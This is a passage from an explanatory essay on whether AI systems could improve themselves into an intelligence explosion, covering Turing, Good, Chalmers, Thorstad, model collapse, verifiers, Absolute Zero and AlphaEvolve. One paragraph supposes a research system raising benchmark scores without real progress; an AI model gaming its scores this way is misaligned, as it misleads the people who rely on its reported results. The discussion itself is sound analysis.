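Two weeks earlier, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues had reported that GPT-6 Astra could edit a different, much smaller model. Changing 0.016% of the small model's parameters raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, Astra was fixing a known fault, and the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra had probably trained on accounts of people doing the same kind of thing. In both experiments, a model did a little of the engineers' job, but neither experiment shows a model steadily learning from its work.

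### Is "frozen after training" still accurate?

The parameters of a particular version of a general chatbot generally stay fixed after training ends. No large developer appears to have announced a general-purpose chatbot that permanently changes its own parameters as it talks to people. When a chatbot's answers seem to include information they lacked a month earlier, usually the company has released a new version, or the software around the model has saved notes or searched the web.

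Some AI products keep learning after they are released. Recommendation systems have long been updated based on what users click. In 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, and releasing new versions within hours. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which makes software for industrial cameras, has added a continual-learning feature to help its models adapt when conditions in a factory change. These are narrow jobs, in which a company can quickly tell whether an update has made things worse.

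This is much harder to check with a general model, which gives developers a reason to keep parameters fixed even if forgetting becomes less of a problem. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses the example of a coding assistant. At present its developers train, freeze, test and release it, so people use the same model that passed the tests. If it kept learning, it could drift away from that version.

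The forum post *are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that continual learning could nevertheless arrive soon, because researchers may already have most of the techniques and only need to make them work at scale. The sleep results give this some support, but the published experiments mostly involve small models, short sequences of tasks or a single subject. A more convincing test would run a general model on varied tasks for a year, without engineers choosing what it learns, and check whether it had improved at the work and kept all its original abilities.

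## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion depend on human-like learning?

The people who first described an intelligence explosion didn't rely on human-like learning, and each gave learning a different role. If an explosion did require machines that learn as people do, the fixed parameters of current models and the vast amounts of text they need would be reasons to doubt that one is near.

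### From the child machine to the ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing (1950) proposed learning as a way to save labour. He thought a computer would need a program of about a billion binary digits to pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years, if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

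Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The machine learns, but a person improves its design, as Samuel later did with his checkers program. Turing's machine comes closest to improving itself when it works out some of its own rules for reasoning, such as not using a slow method once it has found a quicker one.

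Turing also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", like an atomic pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction. If each idea in a mind prompts half a new idea on average, one idea from outside leads to a total of two, including itself, before the process dies out. If each idea prompts 1.1 new ones, the process keeps growing. This resembles an intelligence explosion, but Turing was describing ideas within one mind, not machines that build machines. He didn't claim the comparison was a convincing argument.

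The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, added the missing step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

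The argument depends mostly on how it defines the machine. A machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines, whether it learned that skill or somebody programmed it in. Learning mattered to Good as a possible way to build the first such machine. Good (1962) had already suggested that programming might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build random-looking networks like those in the brain.

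The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
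3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also assumed at each step that no disaster would intervene and nobody would decide to stop.

Learning supports the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The same goes for artificial evolution and for ordinary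 programming, though Chalmers doubted that programming alone would produce AI. So learning is only one of several routes, and it supports the argument because engineers can improve it, whether or not it resembles human learning.

Chalmers also defines intelligence, for this argument, only by how a system behaves. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) take the same approach and point out that a chess program can pursue a goal without being conscious. Someone could therefore accept Searle's Chinese room argument and still expect an intelligence explosion.

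### An argument that depends on one word

None of these authors argued that machines will surpass us because they learn as we do. But people who compare an AI system to a gifted child may have an argument like this in mind:

1. AI systems learn.
2. Anything that learns can learn whatever people can learn.
3. People have learned to build better learning systems.
4. So AI systems can learn to build better learning systems.
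5. Each of these can learn to build a better one still, so an intelligence explosion will follow.

We can call this the learning argument. It changes the meaning of "learn" between its first two premises:

| Meaning of "learn" | "AI systems learn" | "Anything that learns can learn whatever people can" |
|---|---|---|
| Improve at a task through data or experience | True | False |
| Acquire knowledge and concepts as people do | Disputed | Plausible, at least in principle |

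The model y = wx learns in the technical sense, but it will never learn to design a network. No single meaning of "learn" makes both premises clearly true, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The objection that machines don't really learn works against this argument, but it may not work against Good's or Chalmers's.

A machine that learned as people do, from a few examples and over many years, would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. People have always learned this way, and most of them never find out how to build a learning system. Those who do usually need more than twenty years of growing up and education first.

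Unlike a person, the machine could be trained once, copied thousands of times and run on faster computers. In a separate argument about speed, Chalmers supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by human-level designers, who are themselves programs running on these computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and so on, so any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. Physical limits would eventually end this process. To the extent that copying and speed drive an explosion, it comes from differences between machines and people.

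A machine does not have to learn as people do to surpass them at something. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

### An argument that doesn't mention learning

The more serious argument is about what AI systems can do:

1. AI systems can do the tasks of AI research, or enough of them to speed it up greatly.
2. The results of this research produce AI systems that do these tasks better.
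3. The returns don't shrink too fast, so one round of improvement makes another worthwhile round possible.
4. Nothing else stops the process, such as a shortage of resources or a decision to halt it.
5. So the ability of AI systems to do AI research will grow at an accelerating rate to far above the human level.

We can call this the research argument. Its premises don't depend on whether the systems acquired their abilities from experience or understand what they are doing.

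Chalmers gives a similar argument that avoids even the word "intelligence". He asks us to consider some ability G, such as programming, which is self-amplifying. This means that people can build a system with more of G than they have, and that a system with more of G can build one with proportionately more again. If every system is 10% better at G than its builder, then after n rounds G has grown by a factor of

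$$1.1^n$$

and it passes 100 times the human level in the 49th round. We also care about other abilities, such as doing science. Chalmers calls any such ability H, and it will explode as well if large enough increases in G always bring increases in H.

He adds that a system well below the human level in most respects could start the process if it were good enough at making better systems. In 2010 he thought it unclear whether any such system was possible.

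### Does intelligence come in levels?

Some critics deny that there is a single scale of intelligence. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, researchers at the University of Sydney, raised this objection in August 2026. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend the same view at length in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that if we can't rank systems from less to more intelligent, then intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

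Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 for programming and 3 for choosing good research questions, and another scores 5 and 6. If we weight the two skills equally, the first system has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. If choosing questions counts twice as much, the second has the higher average, about 5.7 against 5. Real systems have countless abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of weighting them is partly arbitrary. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which doesn't reduce to one number.

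They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to mistakes that hardly any person would make. The models that could state a rule for coloured grids but then misapplied it fit this description.

The objection that different abilities can't be combined in one score is a good one against graphs that show AI rising past a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein. It is weaker against the research argument, which requires only a particular ability that helps to produce more of itself. We can measure whether programs are getting better at writing programs without also scoring how well they recognise faces.

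But whether AI systems learn as people do affects what we should expect from an explosion. People who are good at one kind of intellectual work are often good at others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against assuming the same of machines. Current models, for example, score above the human average on IQ tests but can't cope with as many situations as people can. A system might become extremely good at programming without getting much better at making peace, one of Chalmers's examples. He leaves open how closely such abilities are linked, though he suspects that enough of them are for an explosion to be interesting. He also notes that the improving system doesn't need the other abilities itself if it can build systems that have them.

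An AI system's strange mistakes are also weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. A model that miscounts the squares in a puzzle might still design excellent neural networks. We would have to test it on designing them, because neither the miscounting nor a high IQ score would show whether it can.

### Can a frozen model improve anything?

Riemer and Peter also object that current models are static, meaning that their parameters don't change during use. This would be a strong objection if an intelligence explosion had to take place inside one model, because a static model can't make itself more capable by changing its parameters.

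In Good's and Chalmers's arguments, however, a machine designs another machine. A model with fixed parameters could write better training software, which its developers or other programs could use to train the next model. That model might then do the same work better. No model would have to learn after its release.

Fixed parameters could still slow an intelligence explosion. A researcher who spends a year on failed experiments usually gets better at guessing what will fail, and a model's stored notes may not capture that. Developers can train its successor on records of the experiments, which preserves some of the experience but takes time and computing power. Without continual learning, a model may also be unable to do some parts of AI research.

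The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different objection in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Kristian Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes it as a close examination of the idea that programs will keep designing better versions of themselves without end. Chiang argues that being intelligent doesn't give you the ability to make yourself, or anything else, more intelligent, just as a brilliant lawyer may have no idea how to improve anybody's brain.

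This counts against inferring, without explaining how, that a very intelligent machine can build a more intelligent one. Good avoids the problem only by defining his machine as better than people at everything, including design. The research argument avoids it by treating ability at AI research as a separate premise, which needs its own evidence.

According to the blog post *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang also thinks that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. The post mostly agrees with him about this but disputes his conclusion. Nobody invents computers alone; people build on one another's tools and discoveries, and each generation starts with more than the last.

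That is a reason to doubt stories in which a lone program rewrites itself overnight, but it is a weaker objection to an explosion involving many systems. A company could run thousands of copies of a model, with access to everything people have published, and the copies could divide up the work and share results. Whether they would make progress as a research community does depends on how well they work together, and we can't tell that from Chiang's observation.

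### Where research might need something human

The research argument requires machines to have the right abilities, whether or not they acquire them as people do. Besides writing code and running experiments, AI researchers form new concepts and judge which questions are worth asking. Critics who say that machines only imitate human learning might do better to argue that machines can't form such concepts or make such judgments.

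New concepts can make a search much shorter. Suppose a network trains badly and the cause lies somewhere in 20 on/off settings, which have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A researcher who realises that only three of the settings affect the problem has at most eight combinations to try. Turing had this advantage in mind when he explained why his experimenter would be faster than evolution. If the experimenter can find the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that would fix it, instead of relying on random changes.

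Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought. So blind search can find improvements that nobody understands, if it has enough time. AI systems without good concepts could likewise try many small changes and keep the ones that help. This works when each attempt takes little time and computing power. When each attempt means training a large model for weeks, a million attempts are impractical, and progress depends on having a good idea of which changes to try.

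The ability to form concepts probably matters more to how fast AI systems could improve one another than to whether they could. The concepts needn't be human ones, since the network that added with angles used a rule no child would think of. But Wu's distinctions suggest that a system that can use a good idea, or even learn one from examples, may not know which examples to look for.

Judging which questions matter is harder to replace by trial and error. Many problems in AI research come with a score, such as the loss or the share of problems solved, so a system can measure which of two designs does better. But somebody has to choose the score. Samuel's program would have learned to lose if he had reversed the sign of one term. A research system could also optimize the wrong score, raising a benchmark result every week while the models got no better at research. The rising scores would look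 like an intelligence explosion, but the second premise of the research argument, that results produce systems that do AI research better, would be false.

Suppose that of every ten hours of research, seven go to running experiments and three to choosing them and interpreting the results. If AI runs the experiments ten times as fast and people still do the rest at their usual speed, the ten hours become 3.7, and research goes about 2.7 times as fast. If the experiments took no time, research would go at most about 3.3 times as fast. This large acceleration would happen only once, unless AI systems also took over more of the choosing and interpreting.

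AI systems might advance research without judging ideas as people do. A company that can run a hundred small experiments doesn't need to pick the best one in advance. Models also train on a lot of writing about which research turned out to matter, and developers could reward them for proposals that work. It is unclear how far these methods could replace a good researcher's judgement, particularly when results take years.

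Even if an intelligence explosion requires forming concepts from a few examples, or learning continually, and language models can't do either, they could still help researchers find a method that can. Chalmers makes the same argument about brain emulation. Even if copying brains can't itself produce anything more intelligent than a person, the copies could help search for a method that does.

### Do the returns shrink too fast?

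In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that artificial systems may approach human-level general intelligence, but disputes the assumption that they will then continue to improve rapidly. His objections would apply equally to machines that learned exactly as people do.

Thorstad first considers how much growth the hypothesis requires. Growth of 2% a year is exponential, but it would take almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase. Even doubling every two years would take twenty years. Most advocates expect faster growth than that, and Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

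Thorstad argues that good ideas generally become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up its rate of progress only by spending far more. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI systems won't remove it.

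The slowest part of a process can also limit how fast the whole process runs. If nine tenths of a computation can be made as fast as we like but the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole computation can become at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and transistors are already so small that the size of atoms limits further shrinking.

These are good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't show whether it would be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. Computer chips got vastly better over decades in which research on them became less productive, because the industry kept increasing its effort. In an intelligence explosion, better AI would add to the effort by supplying more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether this extra effort grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Factories, energy and experiments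 that take a fixed amount of time would be harder to multiply than researchers.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest improvements in performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. For chess, this result depends heavily on the scale used. On the usual rating system, a player who is 400 points ahead has an expected score about ten times that of her opponent. Every further 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in this ratio. Neither the rating nor the ratio is the correct measure of intelligence, which is another reason to ask about particular abilities instead.

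Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more damaging. Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports this by saying that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems to have determined whether they produced a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. This point is close to Chiang's, and it suggests that the difference in design ability may not have been small.

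Chalmers did recognise the danger. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, and gave the example of a 10% improvement that leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. We can work out where this ends:

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

The final system is only about 21% better than its human designers, however many rounds there are. If each round instead brought a constant 10% improvement, the system would be over a hundred times better after 49 rounds. The two processes look the same in the first round, so we can't tell from an early improvement which one we are in.

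Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. They matter more when small losses add up over many rounds of improvement. His argument is therefore a weaker objection to a few years of unusually fast progress than to machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. He shows that Chalmers hasn't established the proportionality thesis, but not that it is false for every useful ability over every useful range.

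### Tools that help make better tools

People in this dispute often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. In November 2026, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of recursion. He said he was writing for himself, not for the company, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in the question.

Weak recursion happens when a technology helps produce more or better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, railways carried the rails for new railways, and software engineers use software to write software. Strong recursion would happen if a technology could plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened, as far as anyone knows. Even people don't qualify, since we pass on knowledge to our children but don't design better brains for them.

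By this standard, he sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. Measurements of faster progress on well-specified tasks don't show who specifies the tasks, and he suspects that people usually do. He supports keeping people in control of AI development but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would affect his employer.

The distinction helps in assessing claims that self-improvement has "already started", which may be true if they mean that models write much of the code for later models, but false if they mean that models run the whole process. Whether such a claim is true doesn't depend on how the models learn. A program could plan and build its successor without learning concepts as a child does, and learning that way might not lead a machine to build anything.

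The distinction between weak and strong recursion also doesn't match the one between slow and explosive growth. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anything so far, and people could keep choosing the questions while AI did a growing share of the work. A system that designed its successor with no help would be strongly recursive even if each gain were half the size of the last. If the first gain were 10%, the total improvement across all its successors would level off at about 21%.

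## Can AI systems improve by training on their own output?

The largest models already train on tens of trillions of tokens, and people write a limited amount of new text, so forecasts of rapid self-improvement often assume that AI systems will produce much of the data used to train their successors. Self-training means training a model on data that it or another model has produced. It can make a model much worse or much better, depending mainly on whether something other than the model sorts the good outputs from the bad.

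### Fit, sample, repeat

Suppose we measure the heights of 100 people and fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. We then discard the measurements, draw 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat.

The variance, which measures how spread out the heights are, tends to shrink. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, and samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, the expected variance is 99/100 of what it was before, so after n rounds it is

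$$0.99^n \times \text{the original variance}$$

After 200 rounds, an average of about 13% of the variance would be left. A few runs that keep much more by chance raise this average, and in the median run only about 2% would be left.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, but the variance still tends to shrink over many rounds. With this correction, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage falls and rises don't cancel out. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the correction. They named the general problem model collapse.

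When models train on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. If one word in a thousand is "carburettor", a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never produce the word, so later models trained only on its output can't learn it.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, the next generation trained on these continuations, and the process repeated. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation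 produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

### Keeping the original data

In most of these experiments, new data replaced the old, but on the internet, model-written text mostly joins what is already there. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a difference. They trained small language models on simple stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch. The loss on test stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

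The mathematics of a simple linear model explains the difference. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the new data in round i is only 1/i of the total, and the error it adds falls with the square of that share:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots < 1.65$$

So the error never exceeds a fixed limit. More data isn't enough by itself. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the generated dataset larger every round but left out the original stories, the models still got worse, only more slowly. Accumulating data also protected a face-generating model less well. Its error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

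GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the data that prevents collapse doesn't have to come from people. Later work has looked for other remedies. *ForTIFAI* (2025), for example, reports that changing the loss function reduced collapse in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

These results undermine the prediction that AI models must get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet. But a model that avoids collapse doesn't necessarily improve. In the example with heights, keeping the 100 measurements stops the curve from narrowing, but however many samples we draw from the curve, we won't learn anything about people that we couldn't learn from the measurements.

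### What a verifier adds

A verifier, such as a program test or a proof checker, does add information. Suppose a model solves a certain mathematics problem 20% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts, the probability that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^8 \approx 0.83$$

With 1,000 problems like this, the model makes 8,000 attempts. About 1,600 are correct, covering about 830 of the problems. Training on all 8,000 would mostly teach the model to keep doing what it already does, since four fifths of them are wrong. Training on only the 1,600 that the verifier accepted makes correct solutions more probable, even though the model wrote all of them itself.

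The calculation assumes that the model can sometimes solve each problem. But a model that scores 20% on an exam may solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case it would solve no more problems in eight attempts than in one.

It also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions, it lets through 320 of the 6,400 wrong attempts, and one in six accepted solutions is wrong. If the problems are harder and only 1% of the model's attempts are right, the verifier accepts about 80 right solutions and about 400 wrong ones. A slightly unreliable verifier may therefore be good enough for easy problems but fill the training data with errors on hard ones, where the model has the most to learn.

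### Why Go was a good case

DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, is the standard example of a system that improved without human data. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it played itself millions of times and within days could beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the best human players.

For each position, the program's neural network gave every legal move a probability and estimated who would win. The program used these estimates to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the one the network rated most probable. Training then shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves chosen by looking ahead, and its estimate of the winner towards the game's actual result. A better network made looking ahead more effective, which provided better targets for further training.

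The rules of Go supply the training signal in two ways. They determine what every move does to the board, so a simulated game is a real game of Go. They also determine who has won, so no person has to judge the play. Because the program always faces an opponent of its own strength, it wins some games and loses others, and the results remain informative as it improves.

Little of this applies to open-ended research. A simulated chemistry experiment is only as accurate as the chemistry programmed into it, and people often run experiments because nobody knows what will happen. Go has a fixed list of possible moves, while a scientist may invent a new instrument or decide that the original question was confused. A research system can also raise its score without doing better research, whereas winning is the whole aim in Go.

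### A model that sets its own exercises

Programming lies between Go and open-ended research, because a computer can run any program but nobody has listed all the tasks worth attempting. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming exercises and then solve them, using Python to verify the results.

Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that Python gives for them, with one of the three hidden. Given a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the model may have to predict the output for 3 or find an input that produces 7. If the program is hidden, the model has to write it from a short description and some examples, such as 3 becoming 7 and 5 becoming 11. Python then tests the model's program on examples that the model hasn't seen.

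To stop the model from setting itself useless exercises, the researchers rewarded it for those it could learn from. If s is the share of its attempts at an exercise that succeed, then

$$\text{reward for setting the exercise} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An exercise the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to exercises the model rarely solves.

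The training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Two models with 7 billion parameters each practised only on code, but their average scores on six mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Comparable models trained on coding problems collected by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. However, some models trained on human mathematics problems averaged up to 45.8, compared with 39.1 for the better of the first two models.

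The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage. The models had already been pretrained on human text, and the gains depended heavily on the starting model. A Llama model of similar size gained about 3 points overall, while the Qwen model that specialised in code gained about 10. The verifier also limited what the model could practise. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs that involve chance, because their output can change between runs and Python couldn't simply compare it with a stored answer.

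### Evolving programs

A system can also use a verifier to improve something other than its own parameters. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system stores the results and uses the more promising programs as starting points for further changes. This resembles natural selection, except that a language model makes the changes, so they are far more likely to be sensible than random mutations.

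AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

It also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. So a model helped to speed up the training of its successors. The gain is small, and it would take 69 savings of 1% to halve the training time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system in designing its chips, and that the system had taken two days to find better rules for managing computer memory, a job that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own accounts, but other developers have reproduced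 some of the mathematical results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine problems.

People still do much of the work of deciding what counts as better. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator. This can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

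### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

Reinforcement learning with a verifier clearly raises scores, but it is less clear whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training and found evidence for the second view. Several of the same researchers also worked on *Absolute Zero*, which appeared a month later.

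They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula that gave 83% for eight attempts at 20%. Suppose a test has two problems, and before training the model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 5%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

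| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the original model can solve more of the test with many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. The original models were also quite likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models produced.

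With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind the right answers to 25 very hard problems from one test. The original model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23 of its own 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

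Distillation, in which a model trains on the written-out reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model solved more problems than the original, however many attempts each was allowed. But distillation is of limited use for self-improvement, because the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

### The replies

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that better reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, about 17%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

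The experiments used artificial systems of calculation, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. Models were trained only on single steps, then tested on problems with two to five steps. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. Some skills got worse, however, because the training maximises average reward and can make a model worse at one kind of problem while improving it at others.

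Whether the five-step example shows a new ability depends on how many attempts we allow. Wang and colleagues say a model lacks an ability if its success rate is below about 2.3%. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues' standard would count that model as already able to solve the problem.

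The dispute continued through 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if the problems come in a suitable order. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the current consensus as a middle position, in which reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability on problems the original model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence. Yue and colleagues had left open whether their result would change with much more training, or with training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns.

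Whether the process can continue matters more for self-improvement than whether we call its results new. In the five-step example, eight attempts would yield a checked solution about 2% of the time before the training and about 77% of the time afterwards. Developers can train the model on those solutions too, which may let it solve still longer problems. A series of improvements in reliability could therefore make a model much more capable than it was at the start. But if a problem requires an idea that the model never produces, the verifier has no correct solution to select, and this process won't supply the idea.

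### When checking takes a year

All of these successes come from fields where a computer can check an answer quickly. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in other fields, where there may be no agreed right answer. It proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning, which requires no answer key, but well-structured reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion.

Some questions have a right answer that takes a long time to find. If testing a program takes one second, a system can run 86,400 tests one after another in a day, and each attempt can build on the last. If it takes a year to see whether a new alloy corrodes, the system can test thousands of alloys at once, but it learns from only one round of results a year.

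Some people conclude that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* covers both sides. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI systems to automate AI research first, because so much of it is code, and then to find learning methods that need far less data. He argues that human learning shows such methods are possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A system that had quickly learned law, video games and drug discovery would probably have a general method of learning, and might need only a few human examples to start on physical work. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way".

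Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the shortage would affect AI research too. Researchers have to judge which experiments are worth doing, run enormous computer clusters and get chips made, and much of what they know exists only in their heads. Even a system that needs very little data can't learn what nobody has recorded. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that collecting enough recordings just to begin would take months, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays would add up to several years.

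Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, sees a similar limit in his own work. To train a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs experts at attacking models, and few are available to hire. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

Davidson's reply depends on whether a learning method that works where answers are easy to check will also work where they aren't. Absolute Zero provides some evidence that it will, because practice on code improved the models' mathematics, but both subjects have exact answers. Skill at negotiating or running a factory may depend much more on experience that nobody has recorded. Better learning methods would reduce how much of that experience a system needs, but they wouldn't shorten a year-long experiment.

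If Reed is right, an intelligence explosion would take several years longer than the fastest forecasts suggest. That would rule out scenarios in which AI systems go from automating their own research to transforming the world in less than a year, but it wouldn't show that the process must stop.

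## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

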